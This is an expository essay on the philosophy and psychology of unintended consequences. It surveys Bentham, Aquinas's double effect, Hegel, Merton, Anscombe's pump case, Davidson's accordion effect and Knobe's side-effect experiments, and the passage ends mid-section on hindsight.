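# What an agent is really doing when its actions have consequences it neither intended nor foresaw

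## Intended, foreseen and unforeseen outcomes

An unintended consequence is an outcome of a deliberate action that the person acting did not aim at. Philosophers, theologians, lawyers and sociologists have written about such outcomes, mostly to ask whether they count as part of what the person did and whether the person is responsible for them. The same questions arise for companies, governments and computer programs, whose activity also has many effects beyond its purpose.

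A gardener wants a clear lawn by the weekend, so he rakes the fallen leaves into a heap and burns them. He knows the smoke will reach his neighbour's washing, and he is sorry about it, but he goes ahead. Then the wind turns and blows the smoke over the motorway behind the houses, where drivers brake and several cars collide. An ambulance takes one driver to hospital with a sore chest. An X-ray there shows an early tumour, and surgeons remove it in time to save her life.

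The clear lawn is the gardener's end. Burning the leaves is his means, since he would not light a fire if the leaves would go away by themselves. He intends both. The smoke on the washing is a foreseen side effect, because he expects it but his plan would have worked just as well if the smoke had gone straight up. The collisions are an unforeseen consequence. He never thought of them, although he knew the motorway was there and could have looked at the forecast. The driver's cure is unforeseeable, because no gardener, however careful, could reasonably have expected it.

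Jeremy Bentham made most of these distinctions in the eighteenth century. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he took the death of William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot with an arrow on a stag hunt, and varied what Tyrrel might have had in mind. If Tyrrel hated the king and wanted him dead, the death was "ultimately" intentional. If he wanted to rob the body, it was "mediately" intentional, because he wanted the death only for the sake of the plunder. If he aimed at a stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, the death was "obliquely" intentional. Bentham called this oblique because the prospect of the king's death was not a link in the chain of causes that led Tyrrel to shoot. If Tyrrel did not think of the king's death, or saw no danger of it, the death was unintentional.

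Modern readers can easily misread "intentional" because it has two senses. A foreseen side effect is intentional in Bentham's oblique sense but unintended in the narrower sense, which covers only ends and means. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the gardener and still disagree about whether he smoked the washing intentionally.

Bentham also put a Tyrrel who ought to have seen the danger in the same class as one who could not have. Aristotle had already separated them in the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, when discussing injuries done in ignorance, such as wounding someone with a missile thrown only to prick. He called an injury a misadventure if it came contrary to reasonable expectation. If it did not, and there was no vice in the agent, he called it a mistake, and held that the fault begins in the agent. The pile-up looks like a mistake. The standard is what one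 could reasonably expect, so a gardener's failure to think about the wind does not make the collisions unforeseeable.

Moral philosophers care about the distinction between means and side effects chiefly because of the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The doctrine holds that a person may sometimes cause serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation, the act itself must be good or morally neutral, the agent must intend only the good effect, the harm must not be the means to the good effect, and there must be a proportionately grave reason for permitting the harm.

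The standard example compares two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's resolve, while the other bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. The number of deaths is the same, but defenders of the doctrine of double effect condemn the first pilot and may excuse the second. Yet a harm does not become permissible merely because the agent foresaw it without intending it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a doctor could not justify treating kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that he only foresaw the death. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require agents to keep the harm as small as they can, which the gardener could do in two minutes by asking his neighbour to bring the washing in.

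### The observer's claim

Someone who reads about the crash may say that the man was really causing a pile-up, and that the leaves are irrelevant. The observer's claim is that the final outcome of an activity is what the agent is really doing. People make this claim about armies, welfare offices and advertising firms as readily as about gardeners, and they can mean at least four things by it.

- On the causal reading, the act brought the outcome about.
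- On the functional reading, the outcome is what the activity is for, as opposed to something it happens to cause.
- On the intentional reading, the agent aims at the outcome.
- On the accountability reading, the agent must answer for the outcome, that is, explain it, repair it or take a penalty for it.

The causal reading is true of the gardener, since there would have been no smoke on the road without his bonfire. The functional reading is false, because the bonfire was for getting rid of leaves and would have done that even if nobody had crashed. The intentional reading is false too. His accountability is arguable, since he could have checked the wind. If the motorway had been five miles away behind a ridge, the forecast had been for still air, and a freak current had carried the smoke over, he would not be accountable, but his bonfire would still have caused the crash.

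The causal reading is easy to satisfy. Hegel, in his *Philosophy of Right*, remarked that an event such as the French Revolution has endless contributing factors, and that anyone can pick out one and hold it responsible. The wind, the drivers who were following too closely, and the planner who ran a motorway behind a row of gardens also helped cause the pile-up. The bonfire was as much a cause of the driver's cure as of the crash, but nobody would say that the gardener was really screening motorists for tumours. An observer who singles out the crash is choosing among true causal statements and needs a further reason for that choice. Usually that reason is one of the other three readings, which needs its own evidence.

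An agent can also aim at an outcome without causing it. In Bentham's example, you mean to run at a man and knock him down, but a stranger does it of his own accord before you move. You wanted the man to fall, but no act of yours caused it. An agent can also have to answer for something he did not do. Hegel wrote that damage my property causes is not my own doing, but is to some extent chargeable to me because the things are mine and more or less under my control. A person whose dog bites the postman is in this position.

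Hegel also made one of the most ambitious versions of the observer's claim. In his *Philosophy of History* he described a man who burns down another man's house out of revenge. The act itself is only holding a small flame to a small part of a beam. But the beam is connected to the rest of the house, and the house to others, so the fire destroys the goods of people with whom the man had no quarrel, and perhaps kills some of them. Hegel concluded that a simple act may involve more than the agent intended or had in mind. His next example was Julius Caesar, who fought to protect his position, honour and safety from his enemies and became sole ruler of Rome. Hegel thought this autocracy was a necessary step in the history of the world, and that Caesar served a purpose larger than his own while pursuing his own interest. He called this the cunning of reason, meaning that reason uses human passions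 for its own ends while individuals bear the loss.

The fire and Caesar's career are less alike than Hegel made them out to be. The facts about beams and houses are enough to show that the arsonist burned down the street. The claim that Caesar was really advancing world history also requires history to have an aim that his ambition could serve. Hegel believed that it has one because he held that reason governs the world. A reader who does not share this belief is left with only a true causal account of how a frightened politician became an autocrat.

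Hegel was much more sparing about accountability. In the *Philosophy of Right*, an agent answers only for what he knew of the circumstances and what lay in his purpose, so Oedipus, who did not know that the man he killed was his father, is not a parricide. Hegel rejected both the maxim that consequences do not matter and the maxim that they are all that matters. He thought that some consequences show what sort of act it was, and the agent cannot disown them, while others are added from outside by chance. He also expected people to know the general character of what they do, so an arsonist has little excuse in saying that he only singed a beam. But he admitted that it is impossible to determine which results are necessary and which are accidental. This is a serious admission, because the pile-up is exactly the sort of result we would want to classify.

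### How an outcome can exceed an intention

The arsonist wanted to burn one house, but his fire burned a whole street. When an outcome is more of what the agent wanted, the observer's claim has some support and the agent's denial is hard to believe. Bentham noticed this difficulty in the case of a man who aims a blow at your cheek and puts out your eye. The man may be telling the truth when he says he never meant to touch the eye, but he will have trouble proving it.

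An outcome can also differ from the aim in kind, as collisions differ from a clear lawn. Hegel's arsonist wanted revenge, but his act was also a crime and brought punishment, whether or not he thought of the law. "Crime" is another true description of his lighting the flame, rather than a later event like the burning of the house next door. An act can be intentional under one description and not under another.

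Outcomes also differ in how far along the causal chain they are from the action. The wind, the drivers' reactions, an ambulance crew and a doctor who happened to look at the right corner of an X-ray all came between the match and the operation. At each step something else could have happened, and several of the steps were other people's free decisions. Distance usually makes an outcome harder to foresee, but not always. A person who posts a parcel bomb sets off a long chain through sorting offices and vans, yet foresees and intends the explosion at the end.

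Finally, the outcome can defeat the agent's aim. Sparks from the bonfire catch the dry grass and burn the lawn the gardener wanted to tidy. Farmers irrigate to raise their yields, but the water leaves salt in the soil, and over the years the yields fall. Such results are ambiguous evidence about the agent's aims. They may show that he never had the purpose, or only that he went about it badly. Even so, observers are especially tempted in these cases to say that he was really doing the opposite of what he professed.

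All of this applies whether or not the outcome is bad, and whether or not the agent foresaw it. The arsonist may have known that the whole street was built of timber, and so foreseen that the fire would spread.

### Why people fail to foresee: Merton's five sources

"The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), by the American sociologist Robert Merton, gives the standard account of why agents fail to foresee so many consequences of their actions. It names five sources of unanticipated consequences. Merton defined purposive action as conduct that involves motives and a choice between alternatives. He was mainly interested in organised action, because organisations usually record their purposes, so an observer can compare the results with them.

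The simplest reason an agent fails to foresee a consequence is ignorance. An engineer who has never heard of schistosomiasis, a disease that people catch from infested water, digs irrigation channels and helps it to spread. Another reason is error, which often comes from habit. A gardener who has burned his leaves for twenty autumns without trouble assumes that it is still safe, although a motorway has opened since the last fire. A third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that an agent can want the immediate result so much that he does not look beyond it. A gardener hurrying to clear his leaves before guests arrive at six does not check which way the wind is blowing.

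Basic values can have a similar effect, when people think an act is right in itself and so give little thought to its consequences. Many American campaigners for Prohibition thought alcohol was evil, and the ban they won drove small dealers out of business and strengthened organised crime's hold on the trade. The last of the five is the self-defeating prophecy, in which a public prediction changes the behaviour it was about. For example, the highways office warns that smoke will cause traffic jams on the motorway on Saturday, so drivers stay at home and the road is empty.

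According to Adriana Mica's *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (2015), sociologists almost unanimously credit Merton's article with starting their debate on the subject. Mica describes his sources of unanticipated consequences as cognitive factors that limit correct anticipation. That description fits ignorance and error better than it fits the hurried gardener and the Prohibition campaigner, who might have foreseen the outcome if they had cared to look. The difference matters on the accountability reading, because not knowing what nobody knew is a better excuse than being in a hurry. An agent who acts on principle may even have seen the harm clearly and gone ahead, in which case it was a foreseen side effect.

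In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton later used "unintended" and "unanticipated" interchangeably, and most social scientists have followed him. Whatever an agent fails to anticipate is unintended, but many unintended outcomes are fully anticipated. A doctor who prescribes a drug with unpleasant side effects, for example, may expect them without intending them. Treating the two words as synonyms obscures foreseen side effects, which helps a minister or manager who knew about a harm beforehand and wants to appear ignorant of it. People may also claim intentions they never had. In the 1936 article, Merton remarked on how hard it is to tell truth from rationalisation when people say, after the event, that they had intended an apparently accidental result from the start. An agent's later account of what he was doing therefore needs checking as much as an observer's does.

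## Where an action ends: the man who pumps poisoned water

A man is using a hand pump to fill the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has contaminated the source with a poison that builds up in the body and has no noticeable effects until it is too late for a cure. A few party chiefs and their families live in the house. The chiefs control a great state, are exterminating the Jews, and may be planning a world war. The poisoner has calculated that if they die, good men will get into power and govern well, and he has told the man at the pump about both the poison and the calculation.

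In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe invented this case and asked what the man is doing. The question has many true answers. He is moving his arm up and down, contracting muscles, and generating substances in his nerve fibres. His arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one spot the shadow looks like a face. The pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm. He is earning money, and when the householders die, somebody will inherit. All of this counts as what he is doing in a wide sense that ignores what he knows or wants. Wiseman explains in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention* that Anscombe wanted a narrower use of the question, which picks out only what he does intentionally.

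The narrower use depends on the idea that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Anscombe's simplest example is a man sawing a plank who may not know that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act, but if he doesn't know whose plank it is, the act is intentional only under the first description.

To sort the descriptions, Anscombe asked the agent "Why?", in the sense that calls for his reason for acting. If he can truthfully answer that he did not know he was doing that, the question does not apply, and he is not doing it intentionally under that description. This rules out what he is doing to his nerve fibres, and also the face he is making appear on the rockery, if he has never noticed it. But if he has found that he can make the pump click out a tune, and does it for fun, he is playing the tune intentionally,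 although it has nothing to do with the poisoning.

The other descriptions fall into an order. If someone asks the man why he is moving his arm, he says that he is pumping. If asked why he is pumping, he says that he is refilling the water supply, and if asked why he is refilling it, he says, if he is honest, that he is poisoning the people in the house. Anscombe called this the A–D order. Each later description gives his intention in the action as the previous one described it, and the last gives his intention under all the earlier descriptions too. So "to poison them" is a good answer to someone who asks why he is moving his arm, and pumping and refilling the water supply explain how he is doing it.

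### Why the series stops

If we ask the man why he is poisoning these people, he will talk about the good men who are going to govern. This reason is sincere, but it is of a different kind from his earlier answers. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, notes that an answer to "Why?" may give a broader description of what the agent is doing now or mention a future state of affairs that his activity may lead to. "Refilling the cistern" is a broader description of the pumping, while good government is a future state of affairs.

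While the man is still pumping, a bystander who knows about the poison can say that he is poisoning the household, but not that he is installing a new government. That also depends on the chiefs drinking the water and dying, and on the good men acting before anyone else does and turning out to be good. Anscombe's rule of thumb was that the less we can take success for granted, the more we have to say that someone is acting "in order to" achieve something, rather than that he is doing it. A woman on the train to a job interview is travelling in order to get the job, but nobody would say that she is getting it.

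Other writers have been less strict. Elijah Millgram's retelling extends the series to "regime change", and the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay, counts saving lives among the things the man does intentionally. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the chain of questions can often be extended into the future. But by asking further questions we only learn more about what he hopes for. Someone may act entirely for the sake of an outcome without that outcome being what he is doing. If the plot fails, the man will have poisoned a household but will not have changed the government.

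### The accomplice, the ignorant man and the wage-earner

In Anscombe's story, the man at the pump is an accomplice. He knows about the poison and wants it to work, so he intends the poisoning as a means to his end.

If another man works the same pump without knowing that the water is poisoned, he makes the same movements and the same people die. He did poison them, but if we ask him why, he can only say that he had no idea. The deaths are an unforeseen consequence of his pumping, and if the poison has no taste or smell, they are probably unforeseeable too.

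A third man knows the water is poisoned and does not care. He says he was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this is not the kind of answer that marks an act as intentional, so the man intentionally refills the cistern but does not intentionally poison anyone. The deaths are a foreseen side effect, because he would earn the same wages by pumping clean water. Bentham would have called them obliquely intentional.

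The accomplice can't escape this way by telling himself at the pump that he is only there for the money and has nothing to do with any poisoning. Anscombe thought it absurd that anyone could choose his intentions by making a speech to himself. The two men would also act differently in some circumstances, whatever they tell themselves. If heavy rain flushed the source clean and both of them found out, the accomplice would lose his reason for pumping and would stop or send for more poison, while the wage-earner would carry on until the end of his shift.

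The wage-earner is still not innocent. The doctrine of double effect would not excuse him, because few people would accept a week's pay as a grave enough reason for letting several families die. In *Mr Truman's Degree*, a pamphlet from the same period, Anscombe wrote that killing innocent people as a known side effect of attacking military targets is not necessarily murder, but that unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder. The wage-earner is unscrupulous in this way, since he knows the water is poisoned and asks only about his wages.

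### The signature at the foot of the order

The pamphlet was about a real dispute over where an action ends. In May 1956 Anscombe unsuccessfully opposed Oxford University's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, the American president who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She said he was guilty of mass murder. According to Wiseman, one of Truman's defenders replied that you cannot make a man responsible just because his signature is at the foot of the order.

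The following February, the philosopher Patrick Nowell-Smith turned this remark into a serious problem. He asked whether Truman's act was signing an order, killing a great many Japanese people, or saving lives, including Japanese lives. If it was only the signing, Anscombe had nothing to condemn. But if the killing is part of the act because it followed from the signing, then the saving of lives should be too, and she had as much reason to praise him as to blame him.

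Anscombe denied that the bombs had saved lives, so she answered with an invented case. A woman who sends her aunt poisoned chocolates posts a parcel, poisons her aunt and secures an inheritance, all in one act. Anscombe admitted that it was colossally difficult to determine the character of such an act. She was lecturing on the problem that same term, and the lectures became *Intention*.

The A–D order largely answers Nowell-Smith. The niece posts the chocolates in order to poison her aunt, and poisons her aunt in order to get the legacy. The poisoning is her means of getting the money, so she intends it, however she plans to spend the money. In Anscombe's view, Truman likewise chose the deaths as his means of forcing Japan to surrender. If the surrender then saved lives, that adds a description at the end of the series, but the killing remains in the middle. Nowell-Smith was right that both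 descriptions could be true of a single act, but Anscombe's moral rule forbids choosing to kill the innocent as a means to any end, and a single such intention breaks it. Her colleagues could reject the rule, and several did, without denying that Truman intended the killing.

### One action, many descriptions

The American philosopher Donald Davidson made acts under a description part of a general theory of agency. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, Davidson (1963) imagined that he flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson said he need have done only one thing, of which he has given four descriptions. He flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light, but that cannot be his reason for alerting the prowler, even though the two are the same action. A reason therefore explains an action only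 under some descriptions of it.

In "Agency" (1971), Davidson distinguished what a person does from what happens to him. A person is the agent of an event if he did it intentionally under some description. If I tip out my cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea when it holds coffee, then spilling the coffee is my action, because I intentionally spilled what was in the cup. If you jog my elbow and the coffee spills, the spilling is not my action, although people may still say that I spilled it. By this test, the man who doesn't know the water is poisoned is still the agent of the poisoning, because he refilled the cistern intentionally, and refilling it was poisoning the household.

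Anscombe thought that a man knows what he is doing intentionally without having to look. Davidson disagreed, and gave the example of someone pressing hard with his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may be making all ten intentionally, although he knows only that he is trying to. Speaks considers a weaker rule, that anyone who acts intentionally must be doing at least one thing that he believes he is doing. The carbon copier meets this rule because he knows that he is writing. But the man who unintentionally alerts the prowler meets it too, so the rule doesn't distinguish the descriptions under which an action is intentional from those under which it isn't.

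Davidson argued that when a queen kills a king by moving her hand so as to pour poison into his ear, the killing is the movement of her hand. In moving her hand, she did something that caused his death. Davidson thought that doing something that causes a death is the same as causing a death, and that in a case like this causing a death is the same as killing. If the killing were a separate event, he argued, we would have to say how it was connected to the movement. The movement cannot have caused the killing, since then the queen would have caused herself to kill the king, which she had no reason to want. She also had nothing more to do to kill him once the vial was empty.

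Davidson concluded that "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." He meant that the queen did kill the king, but that killing him was not a further action on top of moving her hand. In a 1979 footnote, he warned that the sentence is misleading out of context, where it sounds like the excuse made for Truman, that all he did was move a pen.

Some critics think Davidson drew the boundary of action too far out, and others think he drew it too far in. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, imagines a paralysed patient whose physiotherapist asks him to move his arm. He tries, but the arm does not move. His body is part of nature, so if whatever depends on nature is not really our doing, we never do more than try. A passage on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011) objects from the other side that skiing does not consist of moving one's body and thereby causing skis to move,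 and that nobody can walk without a surface that pushes back.

Davidson answered a similar point about shoelaces. He granted that he could not move his fingers in the right way without laces, but he could still describe the movement as the one required to tie his shoes. This shows that a description is always available, but the movement may still depend on the laces, and the man at the pump could hardly make the same strokes without the weight of the water. Still, wherever we put the inner boundary of the act, the poisoning will be either a further description of it or something the man did by means of it.

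### The accordion effect

Joel Feinberg, another American philosopher, had already coined the term "accordion effect" for our freedom to describe an act narrowly or to include its consequences. In the example Davidson quotes from him, Jones turns a key, opens a door, startles Smith and kills him, all with one set of bodily movements. We can squeeze the description of what Jones did down to turning the key, or stretch it to include Smith's death.

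Davidson liked the name "accordion effect" but thought that Feinberg had misunderstood how the effect works. Feinberg wrote as if the action itself got longer when we included more effects. He also wrote that to open a door we must first do something else that causes it to open, which makes the opening a second action. Davidson pointed out that these ideas conflict, because events of different lengths cannot be the same event. In his own version, only our description of the action gets longer. The phrase "the man whose brother went to sea" mentions the brother without making him part of the man. In the same way, "she killed the king" mentions a death without making it part of what the queen did. Davidson allowed that none of this seriously affected Feinberg's thesis, since Feinberg's paper was mainly about other things.

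Davidson also used the accordion effect as a sign of agency. If Jones swings a bat and the ball breaks a window, we say that Jones broke the window, but we do not say that the bat broke it. The effect applies only if the agent intended to do something, though he need not have intended the outcome. In another of Davidson's examples, a naval officer presses a button to call a steward to bring him a cup of tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the *Bismarck*. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but we would not count him as the agent.

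### When did the queen kill the king?

Suppose the queen pours the poison on Tuesday and the king dies on Thursday. If the killing was the movement of her hand, then by Wednesday she had already killed him, although he was still alive. Anscombe raised the same difficulty about her own example, asking when the man at the pump poisons the household. If the poison is slow, he might have moved to another town before anyone felt ill.

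Davidson's reply was that the queen had finished acting by Tuesday evening, and the poison had only to take effect. His defenders can add that a description may come to fit an event long after the event is over. Napoleon's mother gave birth to an emperor in 1769, but nobody could have known to describe the birth that way until he took the title in 1804, which did not change the birth itself. Similarly, what the queen did on Tuesday could be described as a killing once her victim died on Thursday, though what she had done had not changed. "She has killed him" sounds wrong on Wednesday because it implies that he is dead.

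The obvious alternative is to count the death as part of the killing, which then runs from Tuesday to Thursday. But Alvarez and Hyman (1998) point out in *Agents and their Actions* that, on this view, a murderer may die a month before he has killed his victim, and part of his action may take place somewhere he has never been. This seems worse than the problem of the king's breakfast, since Davidson at least puts the killing at a time when the queen was doing something.

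Alvarez and Hyman think the puzzle comes from asking for too much precision. In their example, the queen administers the poison in Elsinore and the king dies in Horsholm. They say she killed him last week, in Denmark. We can add when and where she poured the poison and when and where he died, but after that there is nothing left to find out. They compare this to a 1997 letter to *The Economist* about a programmer in India who repairs software on a computer in London by satellite link. The letter writer asked whether the repair takes place in Bangalore or in London, and thought the question was no longer relevant.

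### Other ways of counting

Anscombe's pumping example is usually read as describing one action, but Wiseman denies that Anscombe had a theory of when actions are identical. In Wiseman's view, Anscombe was describing an order among descriptions, and later philosophers read Davidson's theory back into her book. They came to call this theory the "Davidson-Anscombe thesis" once Alvin Goldman had attacked it in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970).

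Goldman counted many more acts, because he took an act to be a person's exemplifying a property at a time. A different property therefore makes a different act. Moving an arm, operating a pump, refilling a cistern and poisoning a household are four different properties, so the accomplice performs at least four acts. If he pumps quickly, pumping and pumping quickly are also two acts. Goldman thought such acts were connected by generation. One act can generate another by causing something, as when pumping fills a cistern, or by convention, as when holding an arm out of a car window signals a turn. He allowed for other ways too.

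There are good arguments for treating the pumping and the poisoning as separate acts, though this may sound extravagant. The man poisons the household by pumping, but he does not pump by poisoning the household. If the two were a single act, it would be hard to see why "by" works in only one direction. Causes raise a similar difficulty. His pumping made the pump click, but it is very odd to say that his poisoning of the household did. A follower of Davidson has to reply that "by" connects descriptions, not events, and that the poisoning did make the pump click, however odd this sounds.

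Alvarez and Hyman argue that an action is an agent's causing of an event, and that this causing is neither an event nor the thing caused. Most of this debate assumes instead that actions are events. They call the event the agent causes the action's result, and the effects of that event the action's consequences. The result of a killing is a death, and whatever the death leads to is a consequence. Two descriptions then pick out the same action only if the result is the same event. If Fred is the Secretary of State, Mary's making Fred blush and her making the Secretary of State blush are one action, since there is only one blush. But when Jessica opens a trap by pulling a lever, the lever's moving and the trap's opening are two events, so she performs two actions. By this rule the accomplice performs four actions, as he does on Goldman's view, but pumping quickly does not add a fifth.

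They also found a gap in the argument about the queen. Davidson assumed that doing something that causes a death is the same as causing a death, which his opponents deny. The queen had nothing more to do after she moved her hand. But when a white billiard ball strikes a red one, nothing more has to happen for the red ball to roll away, and nobody concludes that the strike and the rolling are one event. So Davidson's argument does not prove his conclusion, though it may still be right.

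The choice between these theories matters less to an observer than one might expect. Davidson, Goldman, and Alvarez and Hyman would all agree that the ignorant man poisoned the household unintentionally. They disagree about whether the poisoning was his pumping under an unintended description or a separate action that he did not intend.

### Which consequences can go into the description?

Davidson wrote that once a man has done one thing, each consequence counts as something he did. If so, we can stretch the description of an action to include its consequences without any natural limit (the "accordion effect"), and the man at the pump has enriched an heir and perhaps changed the course of a war.

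But Davidson was more careful in a footnote. If Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith does so intentionally, we will not say that Jones shot Clifford, and we may hesitate to say that he killed him. We can safely say at most that Jones caused Clifford's death, and some would dispute even that, because Smith's free decision came in between. So the accordion opens furthest with the word "cause", and other verbs apply more narrowly. The gardener whose bonfire smoke blew over the motorway caused the collisions, but he did not crash anyone's car. Surgeons cured the driver whose tumour was found in hospital, though the gardener also played a part in her cure.

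There is also an argument that we should ascribe a consequence to an act only under a description that helps explain the consequence. Suppose the accomplice clicks out a tune on the pump while he works. "He killed them by playing a tune" sounds false, even to someone who believes playing the tune and poisoning the household were a single action. The tune doesn't help explain the deaths, since the household would have died just as surely if he had pumped out of time. "He pumped poisoned water into their cistern" does explain the deaths, unlike "he earned his wages".

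Davidson could accept this as a point about explanation. In his view, one event causes another however we describe them, but we explain the effect only when we mention the features that mattered. That seems right, and it is a useful check on the observer's claim. "He caused a pile-up by tidying his lawn" is true of the gardener, but it makes the crash sound like a surprise. "He caused a pile-up by lighting a smoky fire near a motorway" explains the crash. We can then ask whether he knew that this description was true of what he was doing. He did, or would have if he had thought for a moment. A man at the pump who had no idea that the water was poisoned has a much better excuse.

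Even the description that best explains an outcome may not be one under which the agent acted intentionally. "He pumped poisoned water into their cistern" is true of the accomplice, the wage-earner and the ignorant man, and it explains the deaths equally well in all three cases. The ignorant man did poison the household, but an observer would be wrong to say that this was what he was really up to, because he meant only to fill a cistern. To find out which of the three is at the pump, the observer has to ask him why he is pumping, and then see whether he continues when the water runs clean.

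## How observers judge side effects: the chairman experiment

Anscombe and Bentham would disagree about whether the wage-earner at the pump poisons the household intentionally. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Joshua Knobe (2003) asked people with no theory to defend about a similar case.

Knobe approached 78 people in a public park in Manhattan and gave each of them, at random, one of two short stories. In the harm story, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The help story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care at all about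 that either. Knobe asked the readers of each story whether the chairman had intentionally harmed or helped the environment, and how much blame or praise he deserved on a scale from 0 to 6.

Most people who read the harm story (82%) said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read the help story said he helped it intentionally.

In both stories, the chairman foresees the side effect, because the vice-president has told him about it, and he acts only for profit. So neither foresight nor motive can explain the difference. The experiment covers only foreseen side effects and provides no direct evidence about outcomes like the gardener's pile-up, which he never thought of.

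Knobe wondered whether people just had odd ideas about companies and pollution, so he tried a military story on another 42 people in the park. A lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill orders a squad to the top. In one version, the move puts the soldiers in the enemy's line of fire, and some of them die. In the other, it takes them out of the line of fire and saves them. In the first version, 77% said he intentionally put the soldiers in danger, while in the second, 30% said he intentionally rescued them. Knobe now thought that he and the psychologist Bertram Malle had been too hasty in 1997, when they concluded that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about.

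The chairman experiment produced a larger effect when it was repeated with more people. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published psychology studies at laboratories in many countries, and only about half came out clearly in the original direction. For the chairman study, 7,982 people rated how intentional the side effect was on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help, a gap of 1.75 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread), compared with 1.45 in Knobe's first experiment. The gap was statistically significant in about 95% of the separate samples. FORRT, an organisation that keeps an atlas of replications, also records a successful replication by Cova and colleagues in the same year.

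A Persian-language study whose title means *Assessing the Replicability of the Knobe Effect* did not find the effect in an Iranian sample. The study used a more varied set of stories, so it is hard to tell whether the readers or the stories explain the result. The effect is well established for the chairman story, but it may not hold for every foreseen harm or in every country.

### Why harm and help get different answers

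Across Knobe's two experiments, people gave the agents who did harm an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame, but gave those who did good only 1.4 for praise. The more praise or blame people gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional. Based on these ratings, Knobe suggested that our moral judgement of the harm already affects whether we count it as intentional, so we do not first settle whether the chairman acted intentionally and then decide whether to blame him.

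The correlation fits this account, but it would also appear if people blamed the chairman because they thought he had acted intentionally. A better test is whether disapproval has the same influence in other stories. In 2009 Inbar and colleagues reported that it did. Their 44 readers judged a director's action more intentional when he encouraged gay kissing than when he encouraged kissing in general, which the researchers took as a sign of disapproval that the readers might not have admitted to. When Klein and colleagues repeated the study with 7,117 people, the average rating was 3.48 for gay kissing and 3.51 for kissing in general. This counts a little against Knobe, though perhaps most of the new readers saw nothing wrong with gay kissing.

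In *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, Edouard Machery (2008) offered an explanation that doesn't depend on moral judgement. He argued that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts for the sake of the profits, and that we normally think people incur such costs intentionally. In one of his stories, a thirsty man orders the largest smoothie in the shop. In one version the cashier tells him that it comes in a commemorative cup, and in the other that the price has gone up by a dollar. Both times he says he doesn't care. Fewer than half of the people asked said that he got the cup intentionally, but nearly everyone said that he paid the extra dollar intentionally, even though people don't think it is immoral to pay a dollar more for a drink.

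Knobe's wording may have encouraged readers to think of costs. In one story the vice-president says that the programme will increase profits "but" harm the environment, and in the other that it will increase profits "and" help the environment, so only the harm sounds like an objection. Still, the dollar is not a good match for the pollution, because the man has to pay it to get his smoothie. Paying it is therefore a means, and even Anscombe would say that he does it intentionally. The chairman, by contrast, would make just as much money if the environment were unharmed. The harm is also not a cost to him, since he doesn't care about it. For Machery's account to work, readers must be counting a cost that falls on other people.

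A third explanation is that people use the word "intentionally" to assign blame. Denying that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally sounds like making excuses for him, so people say that he harmed it intentionally. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman raised a similar objection soon after the experiment. As Knobe noted in his reply, they did not dispute that people talk this way, only what it shows about people's concept of intentional action. The large replication fits their view reasonably well, since the gap between blame and praise (2.42 standard deviations) was even wider than the gap in judgments of intention.

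Knobe answered by testing "in order to", a phrase that doesn't sound like an accusation. People were readier to accept that the chairman harmed the environment in order to increase profits than that he helped it in order to increase profits. This counts against the idea that only the accusing tone of "intentionally" matters. But taken literally, the sentence about harm is false, because the harm brought in no money. People who accept it may take it to mean that he did something harmful in order to increase profits, which is true.

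Adam Feltz's review *The Knobe Effect* sorts such explanations by whether they appeal to our concept of intentional action. The distinction affects what we can learn from an observer's judgment. If people use "intentionally" to assign blame, then someone who says that a company intentionally damaged a river is telling us what the company deserves, and hardly anything about what its managers had in mind.

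None of the three explanations implies that people think the chairman was aiming at the harm. He would have had no reason to refuse a clean version of the programme with the same profits. So the 82% doesn't support the claim that he was really out to wreck the environment. Most of those people may have been using "intentionally" in Bentham's wide sense, which covers foreseen side effects, though that wouldn't explain why most people did not say that the other chairman helped the environment intentionally.

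People also distinguish a side effect from a means when asked whether an action is permissible. Klein and colleagues repeated a study about a runaway train that will kill five people. When someone turned the train so that it killed one person instead, 71% called this permissible. When someone pushed a man in front of the train to stop it, only 17% did. Pushing a man is more violent than steering a train, so another pair of stories kept the physical action the same. In both, someone diverts the train onto a side track, where it kills a man and is stopped either by his body or by a heavy object behind him. When the object stopped the train, making the man's death a side effect, 64% called the action permissible, compared with 53% when his body was the means of stopping it. This difference is in the direction the doctrine of double effect predicts, but it is much smaller than in the first pair.

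### Knowing how things turned out

The vice-president tells the chairman what will happen, but nobody told the gardener that his smoke would cause a crash on the motorway. To judge whether the gardener could have foreseen the crash, an observer has to estimate how likely it looked when he struck the match, while already knowing that it happened.

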